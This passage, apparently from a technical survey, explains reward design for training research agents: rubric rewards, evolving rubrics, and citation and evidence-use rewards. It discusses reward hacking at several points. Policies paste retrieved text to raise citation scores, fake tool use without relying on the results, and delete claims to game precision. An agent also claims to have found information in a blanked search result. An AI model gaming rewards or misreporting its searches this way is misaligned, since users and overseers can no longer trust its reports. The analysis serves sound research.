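The products add up to 4 and the weights to 6, so the reward is 4/6, or about 0.67. A fault can have a negative weight. If the rubric also contains "copies passages word for word" with a weight of −2, and the report does so, the reward falls to (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. The denominator leaves out negative weights, so a report that meets every requirement and has none of the faults still scores 1.

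In DR Tulu, the judge (GPT-4.1-mini) scores one criterion at a time. Its prompt contains the question, the report, that criterion and an instruction to ignore every other quality of the report. Shao and colleagues argue that concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's biases than a request for an overall score, although a judge can still get a single criterion wrong.

Partial credit also suits GRPO, because attempts that would all fail a pass-or-fail test can still get different scores. A criterion that every attempt satisfies cancels out, so the policy learns only from criteria on which its attempts differ.

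### What the rubric's author knows

If a language model writes a rubric without retrieving documents, the rubric may omit recent events, such as a city ending its hydrogen trial last month. It may also use an outdated fuel price as a criterion, which would penalise a report that gives the current one.

Shao and colleagues measured how common these problems are. They call a criterion assertive if it specifies what the report should say, as in "The response should mention benchmarks A and B", and descriptive if it only names a topic. Only 22% of the criteria written from memory were assertive, compared with 56% of those written after a search. A model with web access checked the assertive criteria and gave a factuality score of 0.94 out of 1 to those written from memory and 0.97 to those written after a search. Vagueness was therefore much more common than error, although the score ignores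 claims that the checker could neither confirm nor refute. Vague criteria are also harmful, because a report can earn full marks by mentioning a topic superficially or making up the details.

### Criteria written during training

DR Tulu, first released in November 2025, is an 8-billion-parameter agent based on Qwen3-8B. It learned the format of a research report from about 16,000 example trajectories, then trained with GRPO on about 9,000 questions, with eight attempts at each.

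Before reinforcement learning begins, a program searches the web or a database of scientific papers for each question. GPT-4.1-mini receives the top ten results, writes a rubric and links each criterion to the passages that support it. These criteria remain in use throughout training. For about 4,000 questions from a data set that already had rubrics, Shao and colleagues started from the existing rubrics instead.

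Searching once for the original question has the same weakness as ordinary RAG, since it misses whatever takes several lookups to find. The policy does make several lookups, so Shao and colleagues use its discoveries to extend the rubric. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at the question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads all eight, including their search results, along with the existing criteria. It writes up to five new criteria, or none if the rubric already covers the differences.
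3. The judge marks all eight attempts on the old and new criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. A program computes the standard deviation of the marks on each added criterion. It deletes any criterion with a standard deviation of zero and keeps at most the five with the highest values.

Suppose one attempt finds that a city gave up its hydrogen buses because of fuel costs. GPT-4.1 can turn this into a criterion, which immediately raises that attempt's reward above those of the other seven. If the criterion stays in the rubric, it also applies the next time the question comes up. As with pooled documents, a fact that all eight attempts miss can't enter the rubric this way. A false claim on a web page could, but the fact-checking model gave the evolving criteria a factuality score of 1.00.

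The rule for keeping criteria favours those that split the group evenly. With marks of 0 and 1, a criterion that four of eight attempts satisfy has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that a single attempt satisfies has about 0.33. A criterion for a rare discovery, like the abandoned bus fleet, is therefore among the first to be dropped when space is short. A criterion that the judge marks almost at random also has a high standard deviation, so the rule doesn't separate useful criteria from confusing ones. Deleting a criterion that every attempt satisfies does no harm at that step, but if the policy later stops satisfying it, GPT-4.1 has to detect the failure and write the criterion again.

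### What the negative criteria were meant to stop

Some of the new criteria describe faults. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word. DR Tulu also earns a reward for citations, and a copied sentence always agrees with its source, so a policy can raise its citation score by pasting passages instead of combining them into an argument. The model that writes the rubric can see this across several attempts and add a criterion with a negative weight. Its prompt limits negative criteria to active mistakes and rules out negative versions of existing positive criteria.

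They also tested the idea on a fault that would be hard to predict. They trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation. The initial rubric had one criterion, that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some attempts contained Python code that was supposed to create the survey by loading a file of responses and comparing them, which the rubric did not penalise. With evolving rubrics, GPT-4.1 added criteria against irrelevant code, and the code became less common. This shows that the mechanism can work, but a test on one question with a deliberately poor rubric doesn't show how often it catches faults in ordinary training.

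### How much evolving rubrics helped

Shao and colleagues first compared rubrics that stay fixed during training, training a model with each type for 500 steps. They tested the models on four benchmarks that require long answers: SQAv2 (scientific literature), HealthBench, ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench. The average score was 54.7 before reinforcement learning, 54.8 with one general rubric for every question, 55.6 with rubrics written without a search and 56.7 with rubrics based on a search.

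Scores on SQAv2 rose by 7 to 10 points with every type of rubric. On the other three benchmarks, the average fell from 48.5 to 46.2 with the general rubric and to 46.3 with rubrics from memory, but only to 48.0 with search-based rubrics. In this experiment, search-based rubrics mainly prevented losses outside the scientific questions. The choice of rubric may have contributed little to the large gain on SQAv2, because all the training questions were scientific and SQAv2 also scores citations, which had their own reward.

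Adding the evolving criteria improved the average of three benchmarks by up to 2 points over search-based rubrics alone, and the gap widened as training continued. This is plausible, since a fixed rubric provides less training signal once the policy satisfies most of it. The full run took 4,000 steps and about 27,000 GPU-hours, and raised the average of four benchmarks from 53.9 after imitation to 65.6. Most of this 11.7-point gain probably came from long training on rubric rewards in general, and only a modest share from the evolving rubrics.

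The model that writes the rubric doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. When Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, both wrote the new criteria and scored the reports, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models did this work. Because of its shorter context, Qwen3-8B saw only the final reports, without the search results, but comparing eight reports was evidently enough for it to write useful criteria.

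### A rubric as the product of research

DR-Rubric, which Mei, Gu and colleagues describe in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), does the extra searching before training. An agent researches each question over several rounds, basing each query on earlier findings. It looks for the facts and structure a good answer needs, and for common mistakes. A second stage condenses these notes into separate requirements, such as covering at least two efficient attention methods.

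The judge marks each requirement 0 or 1, and the reward is the unweighted average. Some requirements are to avoid a fault, such as making a certain false claim. A report earns a mark for avoiding the fault, whereas in DR Tulu it loses marks for committing it. Under GRPO, the two designs have the same effect if the weights match, because their rewards differ by the same amount for every attempt.

Mei and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions and changed only the source of the rubrics. They compared rubrics written by GPT-5 and Gemini, evaluation criteria that came with existing data sets, and rubrics that the policy researched and wrote for itself.

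| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | LocalSearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 |
| Existing data sets | 73.2 | 42.6 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 37.1 |
| Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| The policy, first round | 70.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 |
| The policy, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 36.4 |

GPT-5's rubrics did about as well as the existing ones and are useful because they need no experts. The policy's own rubrics barely improved its research in the first round. They helped more on multiple-choice exams, where the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 50.8 to 57.0. The comparison varies who wrote the rubric but not whether the writer searched first, so it doesn't measure how much of the benefit comes from searching.

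GPT-5's rubrics averaged 24 requirements of about five words each, while the policy's had about ten requirements of 15 to 24 words. Mei and colleagues also varied the length of the policy's own rubrics. The average research score was 48.7 with 5 to 8 requirements, 45.4 with 15 to 25, 49.4 with 25 to 30 and 50.6 with 40 to 50, which doesn't support their claim that research scores rise steadily with length. On the exams, the shortest rubrics did best. These results are too irregular to give much guidance on how long a rubric should be.

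Training also becomes unstable when the policy writes its own rubrics. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the research score fell from 51.3 to 22.7 by the fourth round. One round earlier, the share of rewards at or near 0 or 1 rose from 5% to almost 20%, which was a warning sign. Mei and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three rounds.

They report that DR-Rubric outperforms DR Tulu with far less training data, but all models in their comparison used a simulated search engine. In that setting, DR Tulu scored 35.5 on DeepResearchBench, lower than it scored before reinforcement learning. With live search, Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised its score on the same benchmark from 39.0 to 45.4. A policy trained with real tools may perform poorly with simulated ones, so the comparison doesn't establish that DR-Rubric's rubrics are better.

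### Writing the question and the rubric together

Rubric authors normally start with a question and have to guess what a complete answer would contain. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (June 2026), Zhu, Wei and colleagues instead decide first what evidence a report should cover, then write a question that calls for it.

The process starts with a topic sampled from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, retrieves documents on the topic and divides it into narrower questions. It then does the same for each question, building an evidence tree to a depth of three levels. Questions that the documents can't support are left out. The finished tree has about 55 nodes on average, of which 39 are end points, or leaves.

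The model then picks about five leaves and works back up, merging their questions into one broad research question. From the same leaves, it writes an average of seven criteria, each with a weight between 0 and 1. About 58% are factual and come with supporting passages. The rest are logical, meaning they concern comparison or reasoning. GPT-5.1 checked that each question matched its rubric. It revised 91.5% of the examples and discarded 7.9%, leaving 9,064 pairs.

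For hydrogen buses, the leaves might cover fuel prices, results from one city, and breakdown rates. The question would then ask about costs, experience and reliability, so it would cover everything in the rubric. For factual criteria, the judge also receives the supporting passages. In DR Tulu, the judge receives only the criterion's wording, so it has to rely on its own knowledge for any fact the wording leaves out.

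Zhu and colleagues tested the tree by keeping the questions and replacing the rubrics. These are the average scores, next to those from DR Tulu's comparison of fixed rubrics. The two columns use different benchmarks and training runs, so only the order within each column is informative:

| Rubric | DR Tulu, after 500 steps | DeepRubric, after 75 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 54.7 | 60.8 |
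| Written from memory | 55.6 | 64.8 |
| Written after a search for the question | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Evidence tree, without GPT-5.1's revision | – | 65.6 |
| Evidence tree, revised | – | 67.1 |

Searching before writing the rubric helped by 1.1 points in DR Tulu and hurt by 1.5 in DeepRubric. One explanation is that each DeepRubric question combines several topics, and a single search may return passages on only one of them. The rubric would then concentrate on that topic, whereas a model writing from memory might spread its criteria more evenly. The gaps are also small enough that repeated runs might reverse them. Together, the two experiments give no good reason to think that one search for the question reliably improves a rubric.

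The evidence tree's lead is larger, but the test favours it. Zhu and colleagues wrote the questions from the trees, so anyone writing a rubric by another method had to guess at a structure that the tree-based rubrics already contained. A real user's question comes without a tree. *DEEPRUBRIC* would have to build one from the question, and the paper doesn't test whether the lead would hold in that case.

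Zhu and colleagues tested the rubrics more directly on 750 pairs of reports. They changed three to five facts, such as names, dates and negations, in one report of each pair. The tree-based rubrics gave the correct report the higher score in 93.9% of pairs and the search-based rubrics in 86.8%, counting ties as half. This is good evidence that criteria with specific evidence catch more errors. A single wrong fact would be harder to catch, since a rubric that misses one of several errors may still catch another.

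DeepRubric's main claim is efficiency. After 140 steps and 750 GPU-hours, it averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 68.2 for DR Tulu after 1,900 steps and 9,700 GPU-hours. It used fewer GPU-hours partly because it searched a local corpus instead of the web. The number of attempts is a fairer measure, and DeepRubric needed 71,680, about a seventh of DR Tulu's 486,400. However, DR Tulu kept improving, and the finished model averages 69.8 on the same benchmarks in Shao and colleagues' figures, although the test conditions differ slightly. DeepRubric reached 69.4 with twice as many questions.

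Zhu and colleagues also had three people compare 30 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, DeepRubric won 12, tied 10 and lost 8. This result is consistent with the two systems being about equally good.

### Learning from human preferences

A rubric can be accurate and still give most of its weight to things readers don't care about. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (February 2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues train a model to write rubrics that agree with people's choices between reports.

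They collected more than 5,000 research questions with two reports each. Reviewers and a language model first removed reports with obvious errors and kept the two best for each question, because comparing a good report with a bad one would add little to training. Sixteen annotators, all with at least a master's degree, then chose the better report, with at least three votes per pair.

Here, the model being trained writes several rubrics for each question, and a judge scores both reports with each rubric. A rubric's reward is +1 if the preferred report gets the higher score and −1 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has two criteria, depth of analysis and number of sources. The preferred report gets marks of 0.9 and 0.4, and the other gets 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 3 and 1, the preferred report scores 0.775 and the other 0.65, so the reward is +1. With weights of 1 and 3, the scores are 0.525 and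 0.75, so the reward is −1. Training therefore adjusts the weights as well as the criteria. A second reward comes from a language model that rates each rubric for coherence, coverage and relevance, and there is a penalty for rubrics in an invalid format.

WebGPT used the same kind of data, comparisons between pairs of answers, to train a model that outputs a score. A rubric generator instead turns such comparisons into criteria that people can read and correct. Lv and colleagues report that their generator's rubrics separate preferred from rejected reports better than generic or prompted rubrics do, and that agents trained with the generated rubrics improve on DeepResearchBench.

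However, the generator writes its rubric from the question, so it still depends on its existing knowledge of the subject, and the preferences don't fill gaps in that knowledge. A rubric can also earn the reward by ranking a pair correctly for the wrong reason. If annotators tend to prefer longer reports, a criterion that favours length will often earn +1. Search-based rubrics supply facts but no evidence about what readers value, so the two methods complement each other. A developer could combine them by giving the generator search results before it writes the rubric.

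### Rubrics for each stage of the task

All these rubrics grade the finished report, and GRPO then gives every query in the attempt the same credit. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, May 2026) extends DR Tulu's evolving rubrics to the work that comes before the report. It divides each attempt into Plan, Research, Review and Answer stages.

In the Plan stage, the agent writes itself a rubric that lists facts to find, points to analyse and mistakes to avoid. After each search, it compares the evidence with the rubric and decides what to look for next. In the Review stage, it matches the evidence to the criteria before writing. The judge compares several attempts at the same question and writes common criteria for each stage. It never scores an attempt by the agent's own rubric, because the agent could then earn a high reward by setting itself easy goals.

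The credit for stage *k* combines its own score *R*<sub>k</sub> with the scores of later stages:

$$G_k = R_k + \sum_{j>k} \lambda_{k,j}\, R_j$$

The factor λ sets how much a later stage counts. Suppose it is 0.5 for every later stage and two attempts both score 0.6 for their plans. The first then scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 in the other stages, and the second scores 0.4 in each. The first plan's credit is 0.6 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.7, and the second's is 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2. Training therefore favours the plan that led to better work, even though the judge gave both plans the same score. SLATE lacks this correction because it grades each step without regard to what follows. RubricEM then computes the advantages separately for each stage, so a good search and a poor answer in the same attempt no longer receive identical credit.

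RubricEM also trains the model to turn finished attempts into short lessons that it can look up on later questions. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.5 across HealthBench, ResearchQA, DeepResearchBench and ResearchRubrics. This can't be compared with DR Tulu's average of 65.6, which includes SQAv2 instead of ResearchRubrics. Li and colleagues report that stage rewards and lessons each improved on grading only the answer, and that combining them worked best.

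### How far a rubric grades the search

A rubric can give full marks to a report whose facts did not come from the agent's search. If Qwen3-8B learned what hydrogen buses cost during its original training, it can satisfy the first criterion without looking anything up, and DR Tulu's judge would not detect this because it is not given the retrieved documents. DeepRubric's judge is given the evidence in the tree, but not what the agent found. Memorized facts may help even more with DeepRubric, because part of its training material is a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which was probably in Qwen3-8B's original training data.

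The rubric also doesn't require a source unless a criterion mentions one. The criterion "States that the city ended its trial" rewards the statement whether the report cites the city's announcement, an unrelated page or nothing. Shao and colleagues therefore reward citations separately. They turned that reward off after 650 steps because it was slow and no longer seemed to help, but restored it at step 3,350 because citation quality had dropped, evidently because the rubric reward alone did not maintain it.

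The score can depend heavily on the writing. In an example from Mei and colleagues, two models issued identical queries for the same question, yet their reports scored 0.500 and 0.875. The higher-scoring report included specific drug names and test thresholds that the other left out. GRPO could therefore reward the queries in one case and penalize the same queries in the other.

Rubric rewards can still improve searching indirectly, because an agent that finds more will usually have more to report. After reinforcement learning on long reports alone, DR Tulu's accuracy rose from 31.9% to 39.0% on WebWalkerQA, which requires finding short answers by browsing websites. It rose by only 0.4 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The WebWalkerQA gain suggests that the policy learned to search better, though it may also have become better at reading what it found.

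To grade the search more directly, a developer could have the judge apply each factual criterion twice, once to the retrieved documents and once to the report:

| Documents meet the criterion | Report meets the criterion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent found the fact and used it |
| Yes | No | The agent found the fact but left it out |
| No | Yes | The agent remembered the fact or guessed it |
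| No | No | The search missed the fact |

The marks for the documents could then serve as the reward for the queries, and the marks for the report as the reward for the writing. Yuanbao Search already applies rubrics to sets of documents, so marking documents is practical, although the judge has to read far more text. The document marks would cover only part of a typical rubric. About 42% of DeepRubric's criteria concern comparison or reasoning, and a search can succeed completely even if none of the documents it returns contains the comparison.

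## Rewarding citations and real use of the sources

An agent can search and then answer correctly without using what it found, or cite a page that doesn't support its claim. For users to check an answer against its sources, training has to reward the agent for using the sources and citing pages that support its claims.

### Checking citations claim by claim

The most direct method is to check every citation. A language model first splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. "The city ended its trial in 2024 because fuel cost too much" becomes two claims, since a source may support only one of them. A program then looks for the cited passage in the trajectory. If the policy invented the web address, there is no passage and the citation fails. Finally, a judge decides whether the passage supports the claim. The judge should ignore its own knowledge, because a claim can be true even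 if the cited passage doesn't support it.

Two measures summarise the verdicts:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}, \qquad \text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Suppose that a report on hydrogen buses makes five claims:

| Claim | Cited source | Does it support the claim? |
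|---|---|---|
| 1. The city ended its trial in 2024 | The city's announcement | Yes |
| 2. Hydrogen cost twice as much per kilometre as electricity | The bus operator's accounts | Yes |
| 3. The buses broke down twice as often as battery buses | A news story about one breakdown | No |
| 4. Refuelling took ten minutes | The manufacturer's data sheet | Yes |
| 5. Battery buses will stay cheaper until 2040 | None | No |

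Suppose an answer makes five claims and gives four citations. Three of the four citations support their claim, so citation precision is 0.75. Three of the five claims have support, so citation recall is 0.6. Neither measure needs a reference answer or gold documents.

The policy can raise both scores without finding anything new. If it rewrites claim 3 as "A bus broke down during the trial", the news story supports the claim, so precision rises to 1 and recall to 0.8. If it deletes claims 3 and 5 instead, both scores are 1. Deleting unsupported claims is often an improvement, but a report that contains only claim 1 also scores 1 on both measures. Citation recall covers only the claims in the report, so it can't penalise the policy for leaving facts out.

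### Fixing the list of claims in advance

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem. The question starts with a charity that supports three health organisations, leads through a hospital, a former capital city, a bus depot and a highway, and asks which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. An agent rewarded only for correct answers wrote three sentences about the highway and the road, each with a citation. It correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission but never identified the city. Its answer would probably score well on citation precision and recall, because it contains no claims about the steps the agent skipped.

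Their reward, CaRR, takes its claims from the question instead of the answer. Before training, a language model breaks each question into single facts with placeholders for the unknown names, such as "E2 is a city famed for its stone buildings". During training, the judge (DeepSeek-V3.2) and a program make three checks:

1. The final response must name every unknown in the statement.
2. The text that the agent saw from its cited pages must support the statement with those names filled in.
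3. A chain of supported statements, each sharing a name with the next, must connect the statement to the answer.

The third check stops the agent from naming just any city with stone buildings. The reward is the share of statements that pass all three checks. A vague or very short response fails the first check, so it no longer earns a high score.

CaRR is looser than citation precision in that the judge compares each statement with the text of all the cited pages together, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence doesn't lower the reward. Useless citations don't lower it either, but Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages to keep the policy from citing everything it finds.

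The citation score affects only attempts with a correct answer. With *R*<sub>o</sub> as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *r* as the attempt's share of statements divided by the highest share in its group, the reward is

$$R = R_o\,(0.7 + 0.3\,r)$$

A correct attempt with the best evidence in the group gets a reward of 1, and a correct attempt with half as much evidence gets 0.85. Poorly supported attempts therefore get negative advantages even if all attempts are correct.

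Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 synthetic questions. These are the 4-billion-parameter model's average scores on four benchmarks of difficult web searches, with a context of 128,000 tokens:

| Training | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 28.7 |
| GRPO with CaRR | 36.6 |
| CaRR without the third check | 31.9 |
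| CaRR, with wrong answers also earning citation credit | 27.1 |

Training with GRPO on correct answers alone left the model slightly worse than imitation training did. GRPO did help at 64,000 tokens, the limit used in training, but the model learned to search less and skip the verification that harder questions need. At 30 billion parameters, CaRR scored 6.0 points higher than GRPO. These gains are good evidence for the method because a different model, GPT-5-Chat, graded the final answers against references.

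The last row matters most for questions without a reference answer. When wrong answers could also earn citation credit, the model did worse than with no citation reward. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to some wrong attempts getting positive advantages, especially early in training, when few attempts were correct. A developer without reference answers therefore can't simply drop the correctness condition. CaRR also relies on questions that contain their own chain of facts, which few real questions do.

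### Searching for show

Even perfect citations don't show that the model relied on its sources, because it can write an answer from memory and then attach a page that agrees. Researchers can test whether the page made a difference by changing its contents and checking whether the model behaves differently.

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) study what they call tool-call hacking, where a policy earns high rewards by calling its search tools in the correct format and answering correctly, even though its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They look for two symptoms. The policy may use one tool or a fixed routine whatever the question, and its reasoning and answers may stay the same when the search results change.

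They measure the first symptom with the entropy of tool use. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of calls that go to tool *i*, and there are *K* tools,

$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

The normalised entropy of an agent's tool use is 1 if the agent uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. Entropy fell during the training of DeepResearcher, an earlier agent that learned from format and correctness rewards. Ma and colleagues also retrained that agent with a larger set of tools. In tests, the retrained agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser, so it rarely read beyond the search snippets. However, low entropy is weak evidence of hacking, because an agent may favour one tool because it works best.

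Ma and colleagues tested the second symptom more directly, by replacing the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next point, while the agent trained with Proof-of-Use called the result unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues print only this example. They report the same contrast across other queries but don't say how often it occurred.

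Proof-of-Use gives every search result an identifier. After each search, the policy must start its reasoning by declaring whether the results were helpful and, if so, listing the identifiers of those it will use. Three rewards use these declarations.

The first reward gives each step +1 if its declaration is well-formed and −1 otherwise, then averages these scores over the steps. In a well-formed declaration, all identifiers must exist, and "helpful" must be accompanied by at least one. This reward checks only the form of the declaration, so citing a real identifier for an irrelevant page also earns +1.

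The second reward tests whether the verdict depends on the documents. Let *q* be the probability that the policy gives to "yes, helpful" after the real results, and *q*′ the probability after a program has altered them. If the verdict was yes, the program replaces the cited documents with text on another subject, and the reward is *q* − *q*′, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7. If the verdict was no, the program replaces one document with a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant, and the reward is *q*′ − *q*. In the main runs, the program alters one step per trajectory.

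The third reward, for the answer, combines a judge's score for how well the cited evidence supports the answer with a score for agreement with the reference answer. Support has more weight at first, and the weight gradually shifts to agreement as the policy answers more questions correctly. Proof-of-Use therefore still needs a reference answer for every training question.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA after it had imitated trajectories from GPT-5. Equal-weight averages over the seven question-answering benchmarks are as follows:

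| Agent | F1 | LLM judge's accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 53.9 | 61.8 |
| DeepResearcher with more tools | 52.6 | 60.2 |
| Proof-of-Use, imitation only | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Proof-of-Use | 57.2 | 67.4 |

Adding a useless tool also lowered Proof-of-Use's score less than DeepResearcher's. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Proof-of-Use's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9 and DeepResearcher's from 38.9 to 31.8. Part of Proof-of-Use's lead may come from being trained to imitate GPT-5 before reinforcement learning, which DeepResearcher wasn't. Imitation alone did badly, but it could still have made the later training more effective.

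It is less clear whether the trained agent uses its evidence. Higher accuracy doesn't establish this, and the second reward checks only the word "yes" or "no" at the start of a step. A policy could learn to output "yes" for any text on the right subject, receive the reward, and then reason as it would have without the text. A stronger test would be to alter the documents in many trajectories and count how often the final answer changes.

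### Reasoning that follows the documents

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) examine the written reasoning between searches. They define three kinds of faithfulness:

- Think-search: the query looks for something that the preceding reasoning identified as missing.
- Information-think: the reasoning after a search draws on the retrieved documents and doesn't contradict them.
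- Think-answer: the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

They applied these definitions to published models whose training had no faithfulness reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two, and a program checked the third by looking for the answer's words in the last piece of reasoning. These are the results on HotpotQA, in per cent:

| Model | Exact match | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
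|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch, 7 billion parameters | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA, 7 billion parameters | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

The two versions of Search-R1 are almost equally accurate, but the one trained with the format reward has less than half the information-think faithfulness of the other. Zhou and colleagues read its trajectories and found that it often issued the next query without discussing the documents it had retrieved. It kept searching until it ran out of turns and then had to give an answer it hadn't reached by reasoning.

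A low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the documents, though, because it can use documents in its context without writing about them. These measures describe how well a reader can follow the reasoning, whereas altering the documents tests whether they affect the result.

Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with a reward called VERITAS, which adds 0.05 times the information-think score and 0.02 times the think-answer score to the exact-match score. They left out think-search faithfulness because, they said, all the models already scored highly on it, but DeSA scored only 25.6%. Claude would have been too slow and expensive to use during training, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate Claude's information-think verdicts.

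Rewarding information-think faithfulness alone worked best. Average exact match on seven benchmarks rose from 0.431 to 0.447, and three training runs of this version scored 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445. The gain is small but probably real, although the baseline wasn't repeated in the same way. Information-think faithfulness rose from 0.608 to 0.697, but the model that supplied the reward also produced these scores. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match rose by about four points while information-think faithfulness barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.354, so more faithful reasoning can't fully explain the better answers.

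The timing of the faithfulness reward also mattered. VERITAS trains on exact match alone for one epoch (a full pass through the training questions) and then phases in the faithfulness reward. When Zhou and colleagues used it from the start, measured faithfulness reached 0.766, but exact match was only 0.433. They attribute this to reward hacking, saying that the policy explored less because it settled early on reasoning that scored well.

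### Rewarding the choice of evidence

If gold documents are available, a program can check the agent's choice of evidence without a judge. *Effective and Transparent RAG* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this in ARENA. The model receives a question with 10 or 20 numbered passages, so it doesn't search. It lists the passages it selects as evidence, writes an analysis that refers to them, and gives a short answer.

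The reward adds 1 for the correct format, 1 for an exact-match answer, and 1 for listing exactly the gold passages, or 0.5 for a partial overlap. An attempt that gets full marks on all three earns a further 10, for a total of 13. The same attempt with one gold passage missing earns 2.5. Listing every passage also earns 2.5, so the policy can't get a high reward by citing everything.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ARENA reached an exact match of 62.8% on HotpotQA, compared with 53.4% for GRPO with only format and accuracy rewards. On MuSiQue, the scores were 40.0% and 33.2%. The two versions also differ in output format and KL penalty, so the evidence reward may account for only part of the gain.

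This reward doesn't check the reasoning that connects the passages to the answer, as one of the examples printed by Ren and colleagues shows. The question asks which party a Kansas official belonged to, and one passage calls him "the Republican mayor of Wichita". ARENA's model listed the right passages and answered "Republican", but its analysis inferred his party from the fact that a Democratic governor had appointed him. That inference makes no sense, but the attempt would still earn all 13 points.

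### Withholding the reward for contradictions

A developer can also search for evidence against the answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a response a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The models they train, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, answer from memory without searching, and only the verifier receives the documents.

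The prompts come from real conversations with OpenAI's models. Before training, a program searches the web for the recorded response to each prompt and saves up to ten pages per prompt. During training, the program picks the eight excerpts that best match the new response, and Qwen3-32B checks the whole response against them. Not splitting the response into separate claims made this check two to four times faster.

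With an all-or-nothing reward, a policy can't make up for an error by adding easy, true statements. If the reward were the share of correct claims, one error in five claims would earn 0.8 and one in twenty would earn 0.95. The all-or-nothing reward is 0 in both cases. But it also makes long answers riskier. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, a response with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36%. The safest response is "I don't know", which contradicts nothing and always earns 1.

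Chen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the original model, which rarely refuses to answer. They also stop training if the score on any general benchmark falls by more than 10%. With these safeguards, the policy stayed informative. Its long answers contained nearly as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones. The share of false claims fell by 39.3%, though its absolute level is uncertain because the paper gives two starting values, 76.2% and 61.9%. On AlpacaEval, which measures general response quality, the score fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a policy rewarded for its share of supported claims.

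On short questions, the policy learned to abstain more often when the prompt allowed it. Wrong answers fell by 44.4% on PopQA and 21.7% on GPQA. When the prompt required a best guess, accuracy stayed about the same, so the policy had kept its knowledge and become more selective about when to answer.

A developer could run the same check on the documents that a search agent retrieves. It would catch an agent that finds the current fuel price but writes an outdated one from memory. A claim that the documents never mention would still pass, because nothing in them contradicts it, so the developer would also need citation recall to require that the documents support each claim.

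### Supported but false

All these checks compare a text with its sources, so they can't detect an error in the sources. If a bus manufacturer's brochure understates the price of hydrogen, an agent that repeats and cites the figure gets full marks for citation. A page written to mislead agents may do especially well, because it can state its claim in exactly the words a judge looks for.

Training can make an agent more credulous. When a Proof-of-Use policy calls its search results unhelpful, it is given a passage that has to look relevant but need not be true, and it earns more reward the more readily it accepts that passage as helpful. CaRR accepts any page that the agent cites, and in one of its published successful examples, several claims about a Soviet spy rest on a fan-run wiki. Chen and colleagues assume that their documents are reliable, but if one isn't, the verifier can reject a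 correct answer for contradicting it. If two documents disagree, any definite answer contradicts one of them, so the reward favours an answer that avoids the disputed point.

A judge could take the publisher and date into account, or require two sources for an important claim. A second source adds little if both copied the same press release, so the judge would also have to trace where each got its information. A simpler precaution is to reward attribution. "The manufacturer puts the price at €5 per kilogram" is true even if the manufacturer is wrong, and the reader can see whose figure it is.

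## Combining several rewards into one score

DR Tulu and DeepRubric add a citation reward to their rubric reward. Most systems also have terms for format, the number of searches, length or cost. Zhu and colleagues train DeepRubric on a typical mixture, in which every term runs from 0 to 1:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

Suppose the policy writes two reports on hydrogen buses:

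| Term | What it is for | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric (0.5) | Content | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Format (0.2) | Output that a program can read | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Citation (0.2) | Support for the claims | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Search (0.1) | Looking things up | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Total | | 0.70 | 0.67 |

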